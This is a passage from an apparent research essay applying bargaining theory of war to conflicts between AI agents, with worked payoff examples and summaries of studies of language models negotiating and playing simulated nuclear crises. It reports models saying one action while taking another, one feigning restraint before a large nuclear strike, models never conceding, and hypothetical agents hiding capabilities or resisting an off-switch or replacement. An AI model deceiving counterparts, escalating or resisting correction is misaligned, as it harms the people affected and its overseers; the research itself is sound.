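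Fighting brings peace by using up the resources that a surprise attack could win. But the players also need a threat severe enough to deter such an attack. In period 12 they have 50 between them, so an equal deal would give each 25. A surprise attack costs the pair 2, has an 18 percent chance of winning the remaining 48, and otherwise leads to peace in the next period, with 24 for each:

0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3.

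Each would therefore rather attack than keep the deal. In period 13, an equal deal gives each 24, while attacking is worth just under 24 because an attack that failed to cause a collapse would lead to six more battles before the next chance of peace, in period 20. So the deal holds, but each side has 6 less than it started with. The prospect of an early peace prolonged the war, because neither player could credibly threaten to keep fighting when both would prefer to settle.

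In the model, fully informed sides can fight for a while and then stop, without either being destroyed. But in this example, the chance that both sides survive 12 battles is only about 9 percent, so nearly all the wars end in total defeat, unlike most of the wars that Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted. Indestructible agents could be in the same position if a collapse meant losing all their computers and money. If no battle could cause a collapse, a surprise attack would win nothing, and the sides would make peace at once.

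### Fighting to escape the cost of deterrence

Peace can also fail when power is not shifting, as in the earlier example of two agents that each received 50 a year and spent 15 of it on defense. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war.

If the rival cannot be removed, a war can at most interrupt this spending. Suppose the winner disarms the loser for a time and takes all of the 80 a year that the war leaves. The winner needs no defense while the loser is disarmed, so before the war each agent expects an average of 40 a year for that period, 5 more than the 35 it has in peace. Once the loser rearms, each agent goes back to spending 15. If the damage remains, each has half of 80, less 15, which is 25, or 10 less than in peace. Two years of disarmament therefore offset one year of damage after the loser rearms, so fighting is worthwhile only if the loser stays disarmed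 for more than two thirds of the time that the damage lasts.

Saving on future arms spending would not be a reason to fight an agent that can copy itself to new machines and rearm quickly. Powell also finds that the temptation to attack grows when arming for an attack gives a side better odds than arming for defense, since attacking then brings an advantage on top of the savings.

### Wars over the sources of power

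A war can have lasting effects even if the loser survives, provided that it removes the source of the loser's growth. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, without destroying Iraq itself. In the running example, B can hold up to 76 a year while A's odds stay at 30 percent, but only 44 once they reach 70 percent. Delaying A's rise by a year is therefore worth up to 32 to B.

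If only the agents' survival is secure, B still has a motive for preventive war, because it can seize or wreck the computers A needs to grow. If their holdings are also secure, B can't do this, but it can rush to claim the sites and energy supplies A would need for new computers. Under full invulnerability, even a stronger A cannot threaten B, so B has no reason to fear A's growth unless both want the same unclaimed resources.

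Sometimes the bargain itself shifts power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, when the territory each holds determines its odds in a war. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, but Fearon finds that the states still do not fight if the odds change smoothly with territory. One state makes a series of small demands, each modest enough that the other would rather concede than fight. The concessions lead to a stable division if extra territory adds little to military strength, but if it adds a lot, the weaker state shrinks to nothing or nearly nothing. An agent that no rival could destroy might lose all it had in the same way, without a battle.

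War becomes possible if the odds jump, as they might when a state gains a mountain pass. Powell finds that a jump of any size can cause war between patient states if the dissatisfied state sets the terms of each offer. If the other state sets the terms, the jump has to be larger than d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points when war destroys a fifth of the flow. Fearon notes that war can also occur if territory comes only in fixed pieces, because a patient state may rather fight than give up even the smallest piece. Agents bargaining over whole data centers could face the same choice.

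In Fearon's main model, a war eliminates the loser. He also describes a version in which a war only redraws the border and the states then keep bargaining, and reports that work in progress gave very similar results. Concessions that shift power can therefore be a problem even when both rivals survive.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives two examples from possible conflicts between people and AI systems. If an AI system wants the right to improve itself, any compromise that allows some improvement also makes it more powerful. If people want it to accept an off-switch, agreeing would make it weaker. Two AI agents negotiating over access to each other's code or over limits on their growth would face the same difficulty, because the terms of the deal would change how well each could defend it.

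### Fighting to hold a wartime share

A side can also find war attractive because of what it holds during the fighting. The Tamil Tigers lost the Sri Lankan civil war, which began in 1983, but for more than two decades they ran a territory with its own courts and bank. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models wars of this kind. During the war, each side holds a fixed share of the stake and bears the costs of fighting. When the war ends, the winner takes everything. The balance of power never shifts, but the sides may differ in how much they care about the future.

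Suppose A would win 90 percent of the time but would hold only 20 of the 100 while the war went on, and that fighting costs each side 10 a year. A is patient and gives 90 percent of the weight in its calculations to the years after the war. B is impatient and gives those years only 30 percent. Averaged over time, war is worth

0.1 × (20 − 10) + 0.9 × 90 = 82

to A and

0.7 × (80 − 10) + 0.3 × 10 = 52

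to B. These add up to 134, so no fixed division of 100 can satisfy both. A better deal does exist. B could keep 80 for as long as the war would have lasted and then hand over most of it. But when the time came, B would rather fight to keep its share, and A knows that.

Spaniel and colleagues show that such wars require unequal patience and a war of middling length. B would get no wartime share if the war ended at once, and A could expect no victory if it never ended. Indestructible agents would therefore not fight to stall if neither could ever defeat the other, but they would still have a motive to if one could disarm the other after a long struggle. Patience in this model includes how long a party expects to be around, so an agent that expected its developer to replace it within a year might fight to keep its gains until then.

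### Shifts of power inside one side

Power can also shift within one side. Powell models two factions inside a state, much like the divided superintelligence that the objector in the 2017 discussion imagined. The faction in power chooses between war and a settlement, knowing that victory would improve its chances of staying in power.

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100, A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake. B would then let A have up to 68 to avoid war. Whichever faction ends up in control of A keeps 90 percent of what A has and gives 10 percent to the other faction. The ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in control if A settles, and a 90 percent chance if A fights and wins. On average, a settlement at 68 is worth 34 to this faction and war is worth about 39, even though A would get only 48 from war. The other faction would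 gain by promising the ruling faction a larger share in return for peace, but it could break that promise once it took control. Making B indestructible would not change this, because the problem is between A's factions.

### How fast AI could shift power

Whether a shift in power leads to preventive war depends on its speed as well as its size, because a slow rise gives the rising side more time to compensate its rival. Suppose A's chance of winning a war climbs steadily from 30 to 70 percent over several years. A could leave the whole 100 a year to B during the climb, then take 56 a year for itself. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the year before, B would accept this rather than fight as long as the climb took at least five years. If each year counts 99 percent as much, the climb would have to take at least 24 years. The more patient the agents are, the slower the shift must be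 for this kind of compensation to prevent war.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Their performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which would produce the jumps that make war possible in Fearon's model. And AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. Goldstein is writing about conflict between people and AI systems. Between two AI agents, only the difference in their progress would matter, since their odds of beating each other would stay the same if both improved at the same rate. But if each advance speeds up the next, a small lead could become a large one.

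*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also report reasons for doubt, since new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change what a military can do, and spying could erase a lead soon after it appeared. A lead that lasts only a year or two gives a rising side little time to exploit its strength, so its rival has less reason to fight.

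*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that disagree about whether a fast race to build human-level AI is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI has become, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state attack a well-prepared nuclear power without fear of retaliation. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who expect a rival to gain such an ability may attack first even if they are wrong.

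The formal condition supports Mueller on this point. B's decision depends on the shift it expects, so B would have the same reason to fight even if it were wrong to expect its rival to surge ahead. Indestructibility would lower the stakes of such a mistake, since the worst B could fear would be losing its holdings. RAND researchers propose a strategy for states that works similarly, called AGI Rideout. It would reduce the risk of conflict by making a country better able to withstand a rival's advances in AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

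### Promising restraint before the shift

The rising side could also try to make its promises believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. They argue that this is difficult because a penalty that deters a country today may not deter it once it is far stronger, and a government with good intentions today may change its mind or lose office.

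Many familiar ways of showing good faith fail. Spending money to prove peaceful intentions does not work, because an aggressive country would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, and so would be just as willing to pay. Public promises put a country's reputation at stake, but an overwhelmingly powerful country might not care about that. Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow arrangement, in which a country hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word.

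In the running example, B fought because it expected to get 44 a year instead of 56, not because it feared for its survival. Indestructible agents would not need a promise of survival, but A would still have to make a credible promise about shares. Under the deal that gave B 60 a year, A would gain 16 a year by breaking its promise after growing stronger. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the year before, that gain is worth 320. To make its promise credible, A would have to place more than three years' worth of the entire flow in escrow, where it could not later seize it.

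Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make it impossible for the stronger side to misuse its power, which it could provide by building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify the systems they knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. The guarantee would also have to cover any successor that a system helped build.

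A weaker promise is sometimes enough. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading country will get one, or that it would abuse one. Each doubt reduces the reassurance needed to prevent an attack. A rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until it does.

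## Private information and fighting as a test of strength

Preventive wars can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. Other fights begin because one side has to guess at the other's costs or strength, and the more it demands, the more likely the other is to refuse. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser writes that a state that threatens another wants to win the largest concessions it can and also to avoid a war.

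### How much to ask for

In an earlier example, B had one of two possible costs of fighting. Using a range of possible costs instead shows how the risk of war changes as the cost of fighting falls. The stake is again worth 100, A would win 60 percent of the time, and fighting costs A 10. B's cost is between 0 and 30. B knows the exact figure, but A considers every figure in that range equally likely. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights.

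B's war value is 40 minus its cost of fighting. If A demands 60, B keeps 40 and accepts the offer whatever its cost. If A demands 70, B keeps 30, so it fights if its cost is below 10. That happens one time in three, and A then gets its war value of 50.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 65 | 1 in 6 | 62.5 |
| 70 | 1 in 3 | 63.3 |
| 75 | 1 in 2 | 62.5 |
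| 80 | 2 in 3 | 60 |

A does best by demanding 70 and accepting a one-in-three chance of war. If it demanded 71, it would gain a point in the two thirds of cases in which B would still accept. But in one case out of thirty, B would now fight, and A would get 50 instead of 70. The gain and the loss both average two thirds of a point, so A gains nothing by raising or lowering its demand.

Real negotiators can make counteroffers, but Fey and Kenkel (2019) proved in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that any equilibrium result of a more complicated negotiation has the same division of benefits and the same risk of war as some single take-it-or-leave-it demand. The procedure still matters, because it determines which demand the result matches. A procedure that always led to the same result as a demand for 60 would keep the peace, but A would rather demand 70. Fey and Kenkel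 conclude that a side free to choose the procedure would pick an ultimatum or something equivalent.

### Cheaper fights are not always rarer

Let C be the highest cost that B might have, and cA the cost to A. If A demands t more than 60, B refuses whenever its cost is below t, which happens with probability t/C. A's average payoff is then

60 + t(C − cA − t)/C.

This is highest when t is half of C − cA, and the chance of war at that demand is

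½ × (1 − cA/C).

The chance of war therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs, not their size. A takes no risk if fighting costs it at least as much as it could possibly cost B, and war follows half the time if fighting costs A nothing.

| Cost to A | Cost to B | A's best demand | Chance of war | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 30 | 70 | 1 in 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 to 15 | 65 | 1 in 3 | 2.5 |
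| 0 | 0 to 30 | 75 | 1 in 2 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 to 15 | 62.5 | 1 in 6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20 to 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

If safety from destruction halved every cost of fighting, wars would be just as frequent, but each would waste half as much. If safety made fighting free for A alone, A would demand 75 and the chance of war would rise to one half. The average loss would still fall, from 5 to 3.75, because A would no longer lose anything by fighting.

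The last row shows how making B indestructible can make war more likely. Suppose that any fight might destroy B, and that both sides know this adds 20 to B's cost of fighting. B's cost now lies between 20 and 50, so A can demand 80 and be certain that B will accept. Asking for more would not be worth the risk, so the two sides never fight. If B then became indestructible, its cost would fall by 20, A would demand 70, and the chance of war would rise from zero to one in three. The risk of destruction kept the peace here because both sides knew about it, and removing it left only the part of B's cost that A had to guess.

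A's chance of winning does not appear in the formula. If it rose from 60 to 65 percent, A would ask for 5 more and B would be willing to give up 5 more, so the risk would stay the same. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2012), in *Changing capabilities, uncertainty, and the risk of war in crisis bargaining*, warn that the effect of such changes is not obvious in general. A country that gains power demands more or becomes harder to satisfy, but its opponent also adjusts.

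### Uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about strength

The example lets A make only one demand. If B refuses 70 and A can ask again before much fighting, A should lower its demand, because it now knows that B's cost is below 10. But if B's cost is higher, B can foresee this and refuse 70 as well. The faster A can make new offers, the less B loses by waiting, and if A can make them fast enough, it has to ask for about 60 from the start. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist cannot keep the price of a durable good high if buyers expect a price cut. A could avoid this only by binding itself to a single demand, which has its own dangers.

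*Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) applies this reasoning to a government that makes offers to a rebel group while fighting it. In one example, the government does not know how costly the fighting is for the rebels, but both sides know that they are equally likely to win and that a war without a settlement would last a year on average. If the government makes one offer a month, the chance of war is 58 percent, but no war lasts more than three months. If it makes one offer a day, war is almost as likely to begin but lasts at most three days. Uncertainty about costs would give AI agents that could exchange offers within seconds even less reason to keep fighting.

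Uncertainty about strength is much harder to resolve by bargaining. Fearon and Jin changed the example so that the rebels would win a fight to the finish 51 percent of the time if they were strong and 49 percent if they were weak. Even with daily offers, a war could now last more than six months. They compare the difficulty to buying a used car, where a seller who gladly accepts a price gives the buyer a reason to think the car is worth less. Similarly, rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that the government could have done better by fighting.

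This problem is worse when fighting does little damage. With the stake of 100, suppose each side loses 5 from fighting, whatever the outcome, and B is either weak, so that A would win 70 percent of the time, or strong, so that A would win 50 percent. A can expect 65 from fighting a weak B, but a strong B would fight rather than let A have more than 55. No single division is better than war for A and both kinds of B. If each side lost 10 from fighting, a division of 60 for A and 40 for B would satisfy them all.

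Uncertainty about B's cost creates no such gap, because both sides would accept a division in proportion to their odds of winning, whatever that cost is. In the earlier example, war happens only because A can ask for more than 60.

### Why no procedure can always find the deal

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and a seller can face a similar obstacle. Each knows only the worst price it would accept itself, so neither can be sure that a deal exists. If both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain. To get honest answers, a procedure would have to reward the buyer for admitting that it would pay a high price and the seller for admitting that it would take a low one, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both rewards. As Fearon and Jin explain, later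 theorists used the same method to study war and found that private information about strength can make it impossible for any arrangement to always avoid war.

A calculation like theirs shows how this works. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B is weak. If A can make only one demand, it asks for 75, and a strong B fights, so the chance of war is one in four. Suppose instead that a mediator asks B whether it is weak or strong and then proposes a division. A weak B would claim to be strong, because a strong B has to be offered 45 to keep the peace, while a weak B can expect only 25 from fighting. To discourage the lie, the mediator has to let some claims of strength end in war.

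The best it can do is to give B 37 for admitting weakness. If B claims strength, the mediator gives it 45 six times in ten and lets the two sides fight the other four times. A weak B that lied would then get

0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25 = 37,

which is no better than telling the truth. A averages 60, exactly what it would expect from fighting at once, so it has just enough reason to take part. The chance of war falls to one in ten, but no arrangement that both sides would join could lower it further. The scheme also depends on A's keeping its word, because when B admits weakness A receives 63 and could get 65 by fighting.

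### Fighting to find out

Opponents can learn the missing information by fighting. In a 2004 model by Powell, two states exchange offers between battles. If they are uncertain only about each other's costs and can make enough offers before the first battle, they settle without fighting. If they are uncertain about each other's strength, they may need at least one battle, and each learns from the offers the other refuses and from the results on the battlefield.

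Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, asks why governments and rebels so often fight for years without serious offers. In the model, the government can never eliminate a strong rebel group, but a weak one may collapse at any time. The government would like to identify weak rebels by making a low offer that only they would accept. But a group that accepted would reveal its weakness, and the government, which cannot commit to its offers, would then worsen the terms. To get a patient weak group to accept, the government would have to pay it a large sum at the start, but a strong group could take the money and go back to war.

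Because no offer separates weak rebels from strong ones, the government makes offers it knows the rebels will refuse and watches whether they survive. The longer they last, the more likely they are to be strong. Eventually the government offers terms that a strong group would accept, and a weak group that has lasted that long accepts them too.

Fearon and Jin give a formula for how long this takes. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 a year. While they fight, the government gets 30 a year, strong rebels get 50 and weak rebels get 10. Weak rebels collapse after a year on average, and the government initially puts the chance that the rebels are weak at 75 percent. Peace with strong rebels would leave the government 50 a year, so it gives up 20 for each further year of fighting. If the rebels are weak and collapse, it gains an extra 50 a year permanently, which is worth 1,000 at a discount rate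 of 5 percent a year. Fighting on is worthwhile as long as the chance that the rebels are weak is above 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

The government's estimate of the chance that the group is weak takes five years to fall from 75 percent to 2 percent. Fewer than one weak group in a hundred would survive that long. But a weak group has no reason to give in earlier, because once it revealed its weakness, the government would offer it only what it could get by fighting on. If the government could commit to its offers and made one a month, the longest possible war would last just under three years.

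Fearon and Jin think this pattern fits real wars better than constant bargaining does. Since 1945 the median civil war has lasted eight years, and combatants tend to stick to war aims that the other side will never accept, then suddenly start to negotiate.

### When no battle can end in collapse

Fearon's strong rebels are, in effect, indestructible, and the government fights them because it does not know this. An AI agent might likewise attack another to find out whether it has backups that the attacker cannot reach. The target could not prevent the attack just by announcing that it had them, since an agent with no backups would announce the same thing. It would have to prove that it had them, and whether agents would reveal what they know is a separate question.

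Fearon and Jin argue that survival reveals something about strength only if the weak are less likely to survive than the strong. If both agents know that neither can be destroyed or disarmed, survival therefore cannot show which is stronger.

One of their examples is a war that neither side can win, in which the government is uncertain only about how costly the fighting is for the rebels. With one offer a month, fighting breaks out 56 percent of the time and lasts about two months on average and three at most, and every war ends in a settlement. The government learns about the rebels only from the offers they refuse. Because the uncertainty is about costs alone, the Coase conjecture applies, and the length of these wars would approach zero as offers became more frequent. Indestructible agents that knew how much damage each could do, and that had not bound themselves to particular demands,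 would have little reason to fight for long.

If agents could still capture each other's computers, a battle in which computers changed hands would reveal something about strength even if nobody collapsed. Slantchev modeled wars like this in 2003, with battles that shift territory instead of eliminating a state. An agent may also be unsure how much damage its rival can do. Unless the rival held back, the agent would find out by fighting, because it would suffer the damage itself.

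### How language models bargain with private information

Researchers have begun to test the language models behind today's AI agents in negotiations where each side knows something the other does not. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had pairs of models negotiate a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for its product would be high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They had ten rounds to reach a deal, and both got nothing if they failed. The study covered 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

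In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, and their contracts created 95.4 percent of the greatest possible value. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational negotiators in the corresponding theoretical model need 1.25. The prompts stated that value shrank with each round, and after this reduction the models kept 66 percent of the possible value, compared with 96 percent for the rational negotiators. The most capable models were slower than the weakest, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75, but they wrote better contracts and never accepted one that lost them money. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations.

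The penalty for delay in this study was only a number in the prompt. A round of bargaining takes seconds, so real agents would lose little by continuing unless they were fighting at the same time.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models play 15,000 negotiations in which only the seller knew the lowest price it could accept and only the buyer knew the highest. In 10,000 of them, some price would have suited both sides, and the models reached a deal in 86 to 98 percent of these, depending on the model and its role.

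As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It still closed more deals than any other model in either role, and captured 77 percent of the gains when selling, by making large concessions after its high opening. The risk-return trade-off, which suggests that the toughest bargainer should lose the most deals, applies to demands that a side will not lower, and o3 lowered its opening price. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and in that role it closed the fewest deals and got the smallest share.

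In the other 5,000 negotiations no price suited both sides, so the correct result was no deal. Sellers facing o3 nevertheless sold at a loss 5 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 11.5 percent of the time. In a dispute backed by force, an agent that made a similar mistake would keep the peace by accepting terms worse for it than fighting.

More information can help bargainers reach agreement but make their deals less equal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, pairing each mainly with copies of itself. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item. Some pairs knew only that a profitable price existed, while others knew each other's exact limits. With four messages allowed, exact information raised the agreement rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 70 to 93.3 percent. But the average equality of the deals fell from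 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0.

When only one offer was possible, GPT-5.1 behaved much like A in the ultimatum example, except that it knew how much it could demand. With exact information, sellers took 97.3 percent of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it.

In another game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. Knowing everyone's exact limits led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so trades that would have benefited both sides failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6 percent of the possible gains when it knew only how the traders ranked, and 64.1 percent when it knew their exact limits. With no private information between them, the agents that knew the exact limits lost gains by competing over how to divide them.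 But exact information helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in a game of exchanging resources, and it helped nine of the ten models when the agents had ten kinds of resource to trade.

### Signals and moves in simulated crises

These bargaining games have no equivalent of an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put models in charge of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an action and separately chose the one they would actually take, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

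Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 percent of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. A player gave up nothing by making an announcement, so in theory a rational opponent should learn little from one. Claude's opponents nevertheless rated it highly credible in 51 percent of their assessments, and Payne concludes that it had deliberately built up trust.

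An opponent's record could be just as misleading. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that its next move would be a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident in the simulation escalated it to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. An AI that never concedes would fight even when a deal is the rational choice under the bargaining model. But a side could win these games by knocking out its opponent, so they cannot show how the models would behave if both knew that a knockout was impossible.

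### What the tests can say about more capable agents

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's crises and Liang and Xu's contract negotiations. It never offered a concession in the crises, but it reached agreement every time in the core set of negotiations. The difference may come as much from the scenarios in the prompts as from any stable trait of the model, so neither result reliably predicts how it would act in a real dispute over computers or money. In all of these studies, the researchers also assigned the goals, and a model that refused a deal lost nothing outside the game.

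Most of the models in these studies are less capable than those now available. Liang and Xu's comparison of strong and weak models gives some evidence of how results change with capability, as the stronger models made fewer costly mistakes but did not settle any faster. Erdogan and colleagues tested more recent systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that extra information helped some and harmed others. They chose their markets to bring out particular features of trading, and their margins of error do not account for variation in a model's answers when it repeats the same game.

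Better reasoning should reduce failures caused by mistakes, such as signing a contract at a loss, but it would not remove the risk that A knowingly takes when it demands 70. An agent that cautiously asked for 60 would never fight, but it would give up 3.3 points on average. As it became a better bargainer, it would demand 70 instead and so fight more often.

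## Whether transparent agents would show each other what they know

In the previous examples, B could not settle A's doubts by talking, because a weak B would make the same claims as a strong one. Proof could settle them, and AI agents may be better at giving it than states are, since one program can let another read its code and records. Whether they would do so depends on what else the proof reveals and how the other side could use it.

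### How silence comes to mean weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that being able to prove a fact can be enough to make people reveal it. They were writing about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to a dispute.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. B is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, with a 30, 40 or 50 percent chance of winning a war against A, and only B knows which. Each side would lose 5 units by fighting. A offers B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning, and B can prove its strength without losing anything.

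| Kinds of B that might be silent | A's offer to a silent B | Who does better by giving proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, middling, strong | 40 | Strong, who would get 50 |
| Weak, middling | 35 | Middling, who would get 40 |
| Weak | 30 | Nobody |

If no B ever proved its strength, A would offer the average, 40. A strong B would then prove its strength and get 50. A can foresee this, so it assumes a silent B is weak or middling and offers 35. That gives a middling B a reason to prove its strength too. Only a weak B stays silent, so A can infer that a silent B is weak. Economists call this unravelling. Both sides can work through these steps before anyone makes an offer, so A always knows how strong B is and no war occurs.

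But B will prove its strength only if it gains something from being believed. If A made an ultimatum that took everything peace saves, a strong B would get 45 whether it proved its strength or fought, so it would have no reason to prove it. Even under the more generous rule in the table, proof is never worth more to B than the 5 it saves by not fighting. If each side lost only 2 by fighting, proof would be worth at most 2. Agents that lose little by fighting therefore have little reason to be open.

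### Why a strong agent may still keep quiet

Proof usually costs something. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies what company managers tell investors, shows that unravelling can survive moderate costs. It fails only if some managers would do worse by paying to prove their news than by staying silent and having investors assume the worst. Parties to a dispute stop offering proof at lower costs, because they can fight instead. If A mistook a B of middling strength for a weak one, it would offer 30, but B could get 35 from a war. Proving its strength would get B 40, so B would stay silent if proof cost more than 5.

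In a conflict, the main drawback of proving something is often what else the other side learns. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country, B, with a hidden weak point in one of two places. If A launched a surprise raid on the right place, A would gain 4 and B would lose 8. If A raided the wrong place, A would lose 6. A would lose 1 on average by guessing, so it doesn't raid. But B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover the weak point. If a strong B let them in, it would get 50 in the settlement and lose 8 in the raid, leaving it with 42. It can get 45 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war. The paper shows that this is the model's only equilibrium if A starts out thinking a strong B unlikely enough, even though B could prove everything.

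*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds the same problem behind the 2003 Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and inspectors free to go anywhere could have confirmed the suspension. But the office responsible for concealing the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents, so Iraq obstructed visits to his palaces and to that office. Senior American officials wrongly concluded that a government refusing inspection must have something to hide, which is the inference that unravelling depends on.

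Weak parties also refuse inspection. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always agree to limit arms if inspection gives the inspecting side no military advantage. Hidden arming leads to war only if the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it sees.

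A strong side may also have a secret advantage that it would lose by revealing it. In the fall of 1950, the United States saw no visible preparations and concluded that China would not fight in Korea. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, while American commanders estimated about 70,000. The Chinese counterattack defeated the United Nations offensive. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models a strong side that sometimes makes the same modest demand a weak side would, so that its opponent will not arm further. It accepts a worse settlement in return for better odds if war comes. An AI agent that had found a flaw in its rival's software would face a similar choice, because proving the flaw existed would prompt the rival to look for it.

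### Disclosure that depends on the other side's promise

The defender of AI bargaining in the 2017 discussion proposed that B promise A a larger share if A proved a hidden advantage. DiGiovanni and Clifton formalize this idea. In their game, each agent learns its own private information and then submits a device, a binding rule that takes the other agent's device into account. The device determines whether the agent reveals its information and what it does next. Both agents submit their devices at the same time, without knowing the other's choice.

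In the example, A could submit a device that promises not to raid and to give B a share equal to B's proven chance of winning, as long as B's device lets A inspect B on those terms. B's device would admit inspectors only if A's device made those promises. If either agent submitted anything else, the other would reveal nothing and fight. With matching devices, a strong B gets 50 instead of 45 and a weak B gets 30 instead of 25. A, which does not know in advance which kind of B it faces, gets 60 on average instead of 55.

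DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version, which covers any outcome that the agents could bring about together and that gives every kind of agent at least what it could expect if the others did their worst to it without revealing their secrets. For each such outcome, some set of devices makes it stable, meaning that no agent would gain by submitting a different device. Outcomes that waste nothing can therefore be stable. In the previous section, a mediator had to let some wars happen to discourage a weak B from claiming to be strong. Conditional disclosure avoids those wars because a weak B cannot prove that it is strong.

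The theorem assumes that the devices bind the agents, that each agent reads the other's device correctly, that no agent can disclose anything false, and that the agents start with the same estimates of what is likely. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the necessary transparency and commitment, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards. The theorem also shows only that a good outcome can be stable. Many other outcomes are stable too, and agents whose devices were set to different ones would punish each other.

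There is also a danger of going round in circles, since each agent wants to know what the other will disclose before it discloses anything itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program, building on earlier work on programs that read each other's code, that breaks the circle by disclosing and cooperating unconditionally with a small probability. An agent that tried to exploit this could gain at most

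u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game and ε is the probability of unconditional cooperation. If u is 100 and ε is 1 percent, the most it could gain is about 2.

### Inspecting copies in a sealed box

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) suggest in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them. An unrestricted inspection would expose everything the copy knew, including any weak points. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore propose putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but cannot act on the world outside. The copies report only what their devices agree to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything the other agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

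Inventors have a similar problem, because they have to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay for it. Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents negotiate for both parties inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner should not be able to read. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a deal releases the invention and the payment together, and if the negotiation fails, the system deletes everything the agents discussed. Stephenson and colleagues find that the hardware can fully protect an invention only up to a certain value, although partial disclosure above that value is still better than none. In a dispute over most of what two agents own, the secrets might well be worth more than the hardware could protect.

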